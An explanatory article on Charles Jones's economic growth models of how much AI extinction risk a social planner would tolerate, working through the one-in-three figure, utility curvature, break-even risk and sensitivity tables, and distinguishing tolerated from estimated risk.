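# Tolerable AI extinction risk in growth models, and how the figures are quoted

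## The question the models ask and the terms they use

Several economists have used economic growth models to work out how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for the growth that artificial intelligence (AI) might bring. The best-known answer comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2023). Jones wrote that, under an assumption about wellbeing called log utility, "it is optimal to take a 1 in 3 chance of ending ...". The sentence circulated on X in 2026, including in a June post by the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026).

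Jones calculated the one-in-three figure by assuming that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six years of average consumption. The rest of the sentence gives the other possible outcome, a two-in-three chance of living standards 55 times as high. Different inputs produce a different figure, sometimes zero. Jones described the 1%, and the 2% he tried as an alternative, as "completely made up". He said he aimed to show which economic forces matter, since an exact answer would depend on quantities that nobody can measure precisely.

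### Why growth and danger form one gamble

Jones argues that the benefits and dangers of AI probably come from the same systems. If they didn't, a society could ban the dangerous systems and wouldn't need to calculate an acceptable chance of extinction. The United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. To raise that to 10%, AI would have to do much of the work of innovation itself. In a standard growth model, this means that the number of researchers, human or artificial, grows at least five times as fast as before. AI that could do this might well exceed human intelligence at many tasks, and many AI researchers fear a system that is smarter than people and has different goals. AI therefore seems most likely to be more dangerous than nuclear weapons in the same future where it raises living standards by more than electricity did.

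That link is a judgement about technology, and it shapes the result before anything is calculated. Jones's imagined decision-maker can use more AI or less, but cannot choose a safe kind that delivers the same growth. Someone who thinks narrow, controllable systems could deliver most of the gains has a reason to reject the gamble as posed, whatever the numbers are.

Jones builds on earlier work by economists on how to weigh lives against income, including a 2007 article by Robert Hall and Jones on the value of life and the rise in health spending. In "Life and Growth" (2016), Jones weighed the economic benefits of new technologies against the deaths they might cause, for example through nuclear weapons or biological hazards. He argued that a society may be better off slowing its growth as it gets richer, or shifting its innovation towards saving lives.

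### Tolerated risk and estimated risk

A tolerated risk is the highest probability of extinction that is worth accepting for a stated gain, according to a model. An estimated risk is someone's judgement of how likely extinction from AI is, which people in the field often call p(doom). Both are percentages and are easily confused, but a tolerated risk does not predict how likely extinction is.

In October 2026 news outlets reported an estimated risk that was the same fraction as Jones's. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit in India that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), which relied on a recording by the broadcaster NDTV. The Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) reported the figure as 33%. Turner said it was an intuitive judgement based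 on his experience in AI safety, not on a formal model, and that the outcome depends on what people do next. A month earlier, in an essay for *The Guardian*, he had put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, in a passage that gave no time limit. Turner's two figures measure different things, since a takeover need not kill everyone.

Turner's and Jones's figures are similar fractions, but they measure different things. Turner's is his estimate of the risk, which he offered alongside a call to slow the largest training runs. Jones's is the risk a society should be willing to accept if the model and its inputs were right. A high estimated risk is a reason for caution, whereas a high tolerated risk, within the model, allows development to proceed, so a writer who confuses the two reverses the argument.

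Other estimates from 2026 are lower than Turner's. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low, the British radio station Gaydio reported. He was worried about superintelligence, which AI might produce by building smarter versions of itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). All these figures estimate how large the risk is, not how much risk would be worth taking.

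The decision whether to go ahead with AI depends on both the estimated risk and the tolerated risk. Someone who estimates the risk at 10% would go ahead if they tolerate 33%, but refuse if they tolerate only 5%. Two people could therefore agree completely about the technology and still disagree about what to do, because they value consumption differently.

### Expected utility and the social planner

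A utility function converts consumption, roughly what a person spends on goods and services in a year, into a number for how good life is. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so any life worth living has positive utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that life today has a utility of 6, life after an AI boom would have a utility of 8, and extinction has a utility of 0. If the boom comes with a 20% chance of extinction, its expected utility is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than the 6 from refusing the gamble. At a 30% chance, it is 5.6, so refusing is better. The two options tie at 25%, which is 1 − 6/8. This break-even risk is the largest one-time risk at which taking the gamble is no worse than refusing it. Jones calls it the cutoff and writes it δ*.

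Jones's paper contains two models, and only the richer one produces a break-even risk. In the simple model, the source of the famous sentence, the choice is how long to keep using AI when every further year brings both growth and danger. The solution is a stopping point, and the tolerated risk is the danger that has built up by then. In the richer model, the choice is whether to accept a one-time risk at the start, and the break-even risk is the cutoff for accepting it. This cutoff has the practical advantage of not depending on any guess about how dangerous AI actually is.

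In both models, a social planner chooses. This is an imagined decision-maker who picks whatever maximizes the sum of everyone's expected utility, and "optimal" in the quoted sentence means optimal for this planner. In the example above, a world of 8 billion people has a total score of 48 billion today and 64 billion after the boom. The break-even risk is still 25%, because population multiplies both sides and cancels out.

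Because the planner adds people up in this way, it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual faces a 10% chance of dying in either case. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively feel extinction is worse, and that a model that included this instinct could produce a lower tolerable risk.

### Log utility, curvature and the ceiling

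The break-even risk in the example depends only on the two scores, 6 and 8. The shape of the utility function determines how much a boom can raise the score.

Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Each extra dollar therefore adds less than the one before, but wellbeing has no upper limit. A person whose consumption rises from $40,000 a year to $80,000 gains 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2), and gains another 0.69 when it rises from $80,000 to $160,000.

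Log utility is one member of a family of functions that differ in their curvature, written γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is any other value

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is overall. When γ is 2, the second formula simplifies to ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility rises towards ū but never passes it. The same is true for every γ above 1. Economists call such functions bounded, unlike the logarithm, which has no upper limit.

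If today's score is 6 in both cases, ū is 6 under log utility and 7 when γ is 2. This gives the following scores.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility with γ = 1 (log) | Utility with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 |
| 1,000 | 12.91 | 6.999 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

The two columns stay fairly close for the first doubling, which is about as much change as people have some experience of in a working life, and then diverge. With γ at 2, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts the score from 6 to 6.98, and infinite wealth would add only another 0.02. A planner comparing today's 6 with a ceiling of 7 would refuse any one-time risk above one in seven, however large the gain in consumption. Under log utility, a large enough gain can outweigh any risk short of certain extinction.

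### Yearly risk and total risk

The simple model takes yearly risk as an input and gives total risk as an output. Yearly risk, written δ (delta), is the chance of extinction in each year that people use AI. Total risk is the chance of extinction over the whole period of use, and for T years it equals 1 − e^(−δT). A yearly risk of 1% over ten years gives a total of about 9.5%, slightly less than 10% because humanity can go extinct only once.

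Jones's one-in-three risk accumulates at 1% a year over 40 years. Turner's one in three covers only ten years, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. Raising the annual risk in Jones's simple model to 4%, with every other input unchanged, including log utility, reduces the optimal time to use AI to zero years, so the tolerated risk is also zero.

Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade works out to a little more than 1% a year, close to the number that Jones made up in 2023. The match is coincidental and loose, since Hubinger said "over" 10% and was judging how the next decade will go, whereas the yearly risk in the model is the risk taken on with each further year of deliberately using the technology.

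### The value of a year of life

The remaining number is the score of 6 for life today. Utility has no natural unit, so an economist needs evidence of how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. The usual evidence is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

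Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that policymakers in the United States value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. This extends the method well beyond the small risks people pay to avoid when they choose a job or buy a safer car. Few people could pay $100,000 to avoid a larger risk.

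To get from a whole life to a single year, Jones takes a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. Dividing $10 million by 40 gives $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption, is 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

Curvature also explains why a year of life could be worth six times what a person spends in it. The first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, and the last few thousand buy things the person would hardly miss. When people say how many dollars they would give up for a little more safety, they are counting in those last, least valuable dollars, so it takes many of them to match the value of the whole year. In symbols, v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings. If every dollar brought the same wellbeing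 and life had no value apart from consumption, v would be 1.

With consumption today set at 1, u′(c) is also 1, so v equals the utility score. That is why life today has a score of 6 in the table. A score of 6 also means that a 1% chance of losing a year of life is as bad for the average American as losing 6% of that year's consumption.

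## How the one-third figure is calculated

The one-in-three result is older than the working paper that people usually cite for it. A LessWrong forum post about a new draft, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* by jasoncrawford (2023), appeared on 26 April 2023 and reproduces a summary in which Jones already mentions "a 1-in-3 chance of extinction". Jones presented the paper in a Princeton lecture series on 26 May, and the summary of the lecture by Markus' Academy (2023) gives the same 40 years of AI use, 55-fold growth and one-third chance. He issued another draft in September 2023, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper in November, and a Stanford research paper in April 2024. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* by Jones (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* that December.

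The September and November 2023 drafts contain identical results for the simple model. Only members of the American Economic Association and subscribing institutions can read the journal's full text, so many people will quote from a free draft. Some of the draft's numbers may not have carried over to the journal, so anyone citing the journal article for a number should check it there. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a September 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) gave tolerated risks of 2% and 0.5% for curvatures of 2 and 3. Neither model in the working paper produces that pair, though his figure for log utility was still one in three.

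### What the planner chooses

In the simple model the planner makes one decision, which is the number of years, T, to use advanced AI. That choice fixes both how rich people become and how likely they are to survive:

c = c0 × e^(gT)

S = e^(−δT)

Here c0 is consumption today, g is the growth rate while AI is in use, δ is the yearly risk, and S is the probability that humanity survives. Both formulas compound continuously, so Jones gets a 55-fold rise in consumption from 40 years of 10% growth. Annual compounding would give a 45-fold rise.

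Jones keeps the model static. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, as if 40 years of progress happened overnight, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. He therefore also describes T as the intensity with which society uses AI. If the planner chooses zero years, consumption stays at today's level permanently, because the simple model has no other source of growth. Only the richer model includes the 2% annual growth that the United States has had without advanced AI.

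To add up wellbeing over time, the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho), so that wellbeing next year counts for slightly less than wellbeing now. A constant stream of u(c) a year is then worth u(c)/ρ in total. At a discount rate of 2%, for example, it is worth 50 times a single year. With a population of N people, and a score of zero for extinction, expected utility is the chance of survival multiplied by what the survivors enjoy:

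EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

### The rule for stopping

Suppose the planner is considering one more year of AI. The extra year brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ × u(c) in expected utility for every year of the future. In return, survivors' consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c). Dividing both amounts by c × u′(c) expresses them as shares of a year's consumption. The cost becomes δ × v(c), where v is the value of a year of life, and the gain becomes simply g. The planner should therefore continue as long as

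δ × v(c) ≤ g

and stop when v(c) = g/δ. Setting the derivative of EU with respect to T to zero gives the same condition. Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio.

The rule leads to a stopping point because v rises as people get richer. Each additional year of AI brings the same percentage increase in consumption and the same danger, but the lives at stake become worth more in terms of consumption. Eventually the expected loss equals the gain. If v is already above g/δ today, the planner never starts.

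Neither the population nor the discount rate appears in the rule. Population cancels as it does in a one-time gamble. The discount rate cancels because extinction would take away every future year of life and growth would improve every one of those years, so giving the future more weight increases the loss and the gain in the same proportion. Jones notes that steady population growth or decline makes no difference either, since it only changes the effective discount rate.

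In the simple model, a planner who cares about people a million years from now tolerates exactly the same risk as one who hardly looks past the next decade. This is an odd result for anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it would prevent all future generations from existing. The discount rate makes no difference because Jones compares a permanent gain with an economy that never grows. In the richer model, where the economy grows even without AI, the discount rate does affect the tolerable risk.

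### Putting in the numbers

Jones's baseline sets the growth rate g at 10%, δ at 1% and v at 6 today. He chose such a high growth rate to give AI "the benefit of the doubt". The 1% is "completely made up", and only the 6 is based on evidence about how people behave.

The benefit-cost ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. At today's consumption, a further year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%, so the planner starts. It should stop when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. The rest of the calculation takes four steps:

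1. Under log utility, v(c) equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, with today's consumption set at 1. For v to reach 10, log c must rise by 4.
2. Consumption must therefore rise by a factor of e^4, which is 54.6.
3. At 10% a year, a rise of 4 in log c takes 4/0.10 = 40 years.
4. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The total risk is 33%.

The planner stops at 40 years because the next year's gain in utility then equals the expected loss. Under log utility, each year of 10% growth adds 0.1 to utility, however rich people already are. A 1% chance of extinction reduces expected utility by 1%, which is 0.06 when utility is 6 and 0.10 when it reaches 10, after 40 years.

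A 55-fold increase is far larger than any a modern economy has gone through. Jones compares it with the roughly 18-fold growth in American output per person since 1870 and the roughly 50-fold gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. He adds that people in those countries are not much better off than most people were throughout history.

The table below shows the results of Jones's equations for other lengths of time, using his baseline inputs. Expected utility is the score for each year of the future, averaged over survival and extinction.

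| Years of AI use | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility if humanity survives | Total risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10% | 6.33 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 18% | 6.55 |
| 30 | 20 | 9.0 | 26% | 6.67 |
| 40 | 55 | 10.0 | 33% | 6.70 |
| 50 | 148 | 11.0 | 39% | 6.67 |
| 60 | 403 | 12.0 | 45% | 6.59 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 15.5 | 61% | 5.99 |

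Expected utility peaks at 40 years but changes little around that point. Stopping at 30 years would cut the total risk from 33% to 26% and lower expected utility by only about half a percent. So even a planner who accepted all of Jones's inputs would have little reason to insist on the 33% risk rather than the 26% risk.

The gamble is also worth less than a 55-fold gain in consumption may sound. This planner would be about equally happy with a two-thirds chance of becoming 55 times richer, and extinction otherwise, or with a guaranteed doubling of consumption and no risk of extinction. The expected utility is 6.70 for the gamble and 6.69 for the doubling. Real output per person in the United States doubled over the past 40 years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024). The simple model does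 not include that kind of growth as an option.

A planner who had survived part of the way would keep to the original plan, because the stopping rule depends only on how rich people are at the time. After 20 years, consumption would be 7.4 times today's and a year of life would be worth 8 years of consumption. Continuing for another 20 years would still be best, and the risk over those years would be 18%. The 33% is the total risk over all 40 years, as seen from the start.

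### A short form for log utility

With log utility, the four steps collapse into one formula. Jones does not print it, but it follows directly from his equations. The stopping rule requires v + gT = g/δ, where v now stands for the value of a year of life today. Solving for T gives

T = 1/δ − v/g

and multiplying by δ gives δT = 1 − vδ/g. The total risk is therefore

total risk = 1 − exp(−(1 − vδ/g))

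as long as vδ/g is below 1. If it is 1 or more, the planner doesn't use AI and the total risk is zero.

The fraction vδ/g is the loss from the first year of AI divided by the gain. In the baseline it is 6 × 0.01/0.10, or 0.6, so the total risk is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. With the unrounded v of 6.25, the fraction is 0.625 and the total risk is 31%.

Only the ratio of δ to g enters the formula, so faster growth does not change the total risk if the yearly risk rises in proportion. If AI brought growth of 20% a year at a yearly risk of 2%, the planner would use it for 20 years instead of 40, with the same 55-fold gain and the same 33% total risk. The 40-year figure is therefore weak evidence of how long the dangerous period would actually last.

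Under the formula, reducing the yearly risk makes vδ/g smaller, which raises the total risk. The planner uses safer AI for so much longer that the added years outweigh the lower yearly risk. The total approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as the yearly risk approaches zero, and never exceeds that limit. The planner's preferences are the same throughout, so a higher tolerated risk in the simple model can reflect safer technology and doesn't measure how reckless the planner is.

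### The best choice and the most the planner would bear

The 33% is the total risk at the stopping point the planner would choose, not the largest risk the planner would accept for the same reward.

Suppose the planner had to accept or reject the 55-fold gain as a whole. Success would raise utility from 6 to 10, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The planner would still accept the gain at a 38% risk.

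In the simple model, the planner stops at a 33% extinction risk because it can adjust how much AI it uses. Each year up to year 40 brings more gain than loss, but the next year would make things slightly worse. Running AI for those 40 years is still better than never starting, by a margin of 0.70. The break-even calculation gives the extra risk that would reduce this margin to zero if the reward stayed the same.

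For log utility there is a simple link between the two figures. Utility today is v, and utility at the stopping point is g/δ, so the break-even risk is 1 − vδ/g. That is the expression inside the exponential in the short form. It follows that

total risk = 1 − exp(−break-even risk)

and the planner's chosen risk is always lower than the break-even risk for the gain it gets. In the baseline, 40% becomes 33%.

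If the planner had to keep using AI beyond year 40, it would accept a risk above 40%, because consumption would keep rising along with the danger. The last row of the table shows that using AI for about 95 years is roughly as good as not using it at all, and the total risk by then is 61%. Describing 33% as the planner's limit therefore understates what log utility permits, whichever limit is meant.

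### The one-time version in Jones's 2025 talks

In the 2024 article from SIEPR, Jones said that people with log preferences "are willing to take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone" for a 50-fold increase in consumption. His statement includes the size of the reward and is true in the model, though these people would also take a somewhat larger chance.

In his 2025 talks, Jones posed a different problem. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year if all goes well, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. He asked how large a chance you would take. In his January slides for the International Monetary Fund, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), he called this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicists who calculated the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Those slides gave no figure for log utility. In August, Jones answered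 the question on a slide with "Willing to take a 33% risk!", and he repeated the answer in a later set of slides (Jones, 2025). At the San Francisco Fed, he said that the standard model implies accepting a one-in-three chance "to get 10% growth", and that he would never take such a chance himself. By May 2026 he had dropped both the question and the 33% from a similar talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), although he still listed the paper among his sources.

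The Oppenheimer question differs from the simple model mainly in what the planner decides. In the question, the amount of AI is fixed, so the answer should be a break-even risk, whereas the model's 33% is the total risk at a stopping point the planner chose. The reward also differs, because the model has a 55-fold gain followed by no growth, while the question has growth of 10% a year with no stated end. Calling the risk "one-time" is a smaller difficulty, since all the danger arrives at once in the simple model too.

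Jones's richer model addresses the second problem. The working paper gives a break-even risk of 35% for growth of 10% a year, no improvement in life expectancy and a curvature of 1.01, which is very close to log utility. This is close enough to 33% that the two could be mistaken for the same result in a talk, but they come from different calculations, and only the 33% depends on the invented yearly risk.

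## How the figure changes with the assumptions

Four inputs determine the total risk in the simple model: the yearly risk, the growth rate that AI brings, the value of a year of life, and the curvature of the utility function. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the other three at the baseline. Rows marked "published" come from Jones's working paper, and rows marked "calculated" follow from his equations.

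| Input changed | Years of AI use | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40 | 55 | 33% | Published |
| Yearly risk 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% | Calculated |
| Yearly risk 1.5% | 7 | 1.9 | 10% | Calculated |
| Yearly risk 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% | Published |
| AI growth 6% or less | 0 | 1 | 0% | Calculated |
| AI growth 8% | 25 | 7.4 | 22% | Calculated |
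| AI growth 15% | 60 | 8,100 | 45% | Calculated |
| Year of life worth 4 | 60 | 403 | 45% | Calculated |
| Year of life worth 8 | 20 | 7.4 | 18% | Calculated |
| Year of life worth 10 or more | 0 | 1 | 0% | Calculated |
| Curvature 1.1 | 22 | 9.3 | 20% | Calculated |
| Curvature 1.3 | 12 | 3.3 | 11% | Calculated |
| Curvature 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 8% | Calculated |
| Curvature 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Published |
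| Curvature 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Published |

### Why safer AI can mean a larger total risk

Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the total risk the planner accepts from 33% to zero. At 2%, the expected loss from the first year of AI is 2% × 6, or 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain from growth. The planner rejects AI entirely once the yearly risk passes 1.67%, which is 10% divided by 6. Jones thought that both 1% and 2% were well within the range of reasonable uncertainty about the danger. So even a reader who accepts log utility can't tell from the model whether society should use AI for 40 years or shut it down at once.

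Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% raises the total risk to 50%. Utility is 6 today, and the planner now stops when it reaches 20 instead of 10, a rise of 14 units instead of 4. At 10% growth each unit takes ten years, so the planner uses AI for 140 years instead of 40.

With safer AI, any given gain in consumption carries less total risk. If the planner stopped at the same 55-fold rise in consumption, a yearly risk of 0.5% would add up to only 18%. The total reaches 50% because log utility still gives some value to further gains at very high consumption, so the planner continues until consumption is 1.2 million times today's.

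With a curvature of 2, this effect almost disappears. The total risk is 4.4% at a yearly risk of 1%, 5.3% at 0.5%, and 2.6% at 0.1%. If a year of life is worth 6, the total cannot exceed about 5.4% at any combination of growth rate and yearly risk. Someone who believes in a curvature of 2 therefore knows roughly what the simple model implies, even if they are quite unsure about the technology.

A planner with log utility would never start using AI if a year of life were worth at least 10 times annual consumption. It would be worth that much if a statistical life were valued at $16 million instead of $10 million, with the same life expectancy and consumption.

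### How fast AI might make the economy grow

The log-utility planner uses AI only if it brings yearly growth of more than six times the yearly risk, so a 1% risk requires growth above 6%. Jones chose a growth rate of 10% as a generous assumption about AI, and economists disagree about how generous it is.

People who build AI often expect growth at least that fast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. They also cite the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that it could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. Moll and Imas themselves consider rates above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty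 is enormous.

Moll and Imas are not sceptical about the technology. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and they show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. Their doubt concerns everything else that has to go right:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not shift their spending to personal services or to goods that depend on scarce physical inputs.
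- Someone has to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value.
- Automated research has to make technology itself improve explosively.

Double-digit growth needs all five. Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be, since growth rates that sound modest can have large effects over time. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They have bet that real output per person in the United States will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They make no claim about 2080, so their argument doesn't rule out a 55-fold rise in consumption that takes much longer.

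Jones's later research on growth also points to a slow acceleration, which he summed up in his February 2026 slides as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential, so output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second version, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

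In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe three paths for the American economy up to 2030, one with growth faster than 10%. In that "extreme" scenario, growth reaches 15% a year and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and their model leaves out catastrophic risk. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied an economy about 8% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, close to the middle scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes growth in that scenario as twice the normal rate, which is still below the 6% threshold.

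Anthropic says on the same page that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that recursively improves itself. That supports Jones's premise that very fast growth and serious danger would come from the same systems. It also means that one can't pair the 15% from that scenario with a yearly risk suited to less dangerous AI.

Other models give faster growth. In simulations for 2025 to 2045 by the research organisation RAND, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to the usual 2%, that would be 5.8%, just under the threshold. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of them. Epoch AI's result differs from that of Jones and Tonetti because they disagree about how badly the remaining human tasks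 would hold back the rest.

In the simple model, a forecast of slow growth rules out using AI only if the yearly risk does not fall along with growth. With 4.5% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the tolerated risk is zero. But weaker AI could be both less productive and less dangerous, and the tolerated risk depends only on the ratio of growth to yearly risk. With 4.5% growth and a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner uses AI for 67 years and the total risk is 28%.

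In his 2026 essay, Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward. Large gains have to wait until machines can do nearly every task, whereas a bad actor could do great harm by breaking one link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. If he is right, the early years would bring less growth relative to the danger than the baseline assumes.

A smaller correction applies even if growth does reach 10%. The simple model attributes all of that growth to AI, although the American economy already grows at 2% a year. Attributing only the extra 8 percentage points to AI reduces the total risk from 33% to about 22%. This adjustment is rough, and the richer model makes it properly.

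### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Curvature has the largest effect of any input that economists try to measure. It determines how quickly the value of a year of life rises from 6 to the stopping point of 10 as consumption grows. Under log utility, consumption must rise 55-fold. With a curvature of 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so consumption needs to rise only 57%, which takes four and a half years at 10% growth.

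Most of the fall in tolerated risk happens as curvature rises just above 1, the value for log utility. Raising curvature from 1 to 1.1 cuts the total risk from 33% to 20%, while raising it from 2 to 3 cuts it only from 4% to 2%. At a curvature of 0.9 or less, with the other baseline inputs, the planner never stops and the total risk approaches 100%. A small error in measuring curvature near 1 therefore changes the tolerated risk a great deal.

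Empirical estimates of curvature fall on that slope. Raj Chetty, in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), inferred curvature from how people change their working hours when wages and incomes change. The average across 33 studies was about 1, and he argued that none supported a value above 2. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), estimated 1.26 from happiness surveys in many countries. The simple model gives a total risk of 12% at a curvature of 1.26.

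Governments use similar values when they compare gains to richer and poorer people. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, uses 1.3, which implies 11%. For the discount rate, the same manual uses 1, which implies 33%. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the American government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, recommended 1.4, which implies 9%. The Trump administration withdrew that revision in 2025.

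Jones compares log utility with curvatures of 2 and 3, leaving out the values between 1 and 2, where much of this evidence lies. For a curvature of 1.3, the simple model's answer is neither one in three nor 4%.

Another check is how the value of a statistical life changes as people get richer. The model predicts that when income rises by 1%, this value rises by the curvature plus 1/v, in percent. With v at 6, that is about 1.2% under log utility and 2.2% with a curvature of 2. W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy (2003), who reviewed studies of the extra pay for dangerous jobs, estimated 0.5–0.6%. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004), who studied the United States from 1940 to 1980, found 1.5–1.7%, which corresponds to a curvature between about 1.3 and 1.5. Both estimates are too low to fit a curvature of 2.

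Log utility also works better at low incomes. With a curvature of 2, Jones's formula gives a negative score to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that they were better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that, and so did most people in history. The threshold is about $11,000 with a curvature of 3 and about $100 under log utility. Jones acknowledges part of this problem in a note to one of his graphs, where he says there are reasons to think a year of life can't be worth less than a year's consumption. With a curvature of 2, it is worth less than that for anyone who consumes less than two-sevenths of the average.

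These arguments support low curvature within the range of incomes economists have observed. The one-in-three figure depends on consumption between 1 and 55 times the present American average, a range in which hardly anyone has lived. Curvature might be close to 1 for people escaping poverty and much higher for people who already have everything they can think of buying. No single value can describe that pattern, and data on working hours or happiness can't rule it out.

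Jones has a different reason for preferring values above 1. At 1 or below, a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty, which he finds "unappealing". He also notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on values above 1. His objection to log utility has some force, since few people would take a 99% chance of extinction for any amount of wealth. But it is strongest at extreme wealth, and less relevant to whether the formula works for a doubling or a tenfold rise.

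The tolerable risk also depends on how rich a person already is. With a curvature of 2, the best point to stop using AI is the same for everyone, at 1.57 times today's average American consumption. Someone who now consumes half the average would use AI for about 11 years to get there, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average has already passed that point and would refuse to start. Under log utility, the stopping point is so far away that current consumption matters less, and the poorer person would accept a 37% risk and the richer one 28%. Jones concludes that the poor, at home and abroad, should be more willing to gamble than the rich. On a slide in late 2025, beneath the 33% result, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, the people who build AI would be more willing to gamble than most of those who share the risk.

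### A one-time risk, compared with ordinary growth

In Jones's richer model, the single chance of extinction comes on the day society adopts AI, and if humanity survives, growth is faster forever. If society refuses, consumption still grows at 2% a year. The break-even risk is

δ* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI)

W is the sum of everyone's future utility, counted per person alive today. For a curvature above 1, with today's consumption set at 1, it is

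W = ū/r − 1 / ((γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g))

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were always at the ceiling, ū. The second term is the shortfall from that ceiling, which is smaller when growth g is faster. The effective discount rate is r = ρ − b + m, where ρ is the planner's discount rate, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Deaths raise r because they reduce the number of people who will enjoy the future, and births lower it. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1% (a life expectancy of 100 years), so r is 2%.

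With a curvature of 2 the arithmetic is short. A year of life is worth 6 today, so ū is 7.

1. At the ceiling forever, the future would be worth 7/0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so W is 325.
3. With AI and 10% growth, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so W is 341.7.
4. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.
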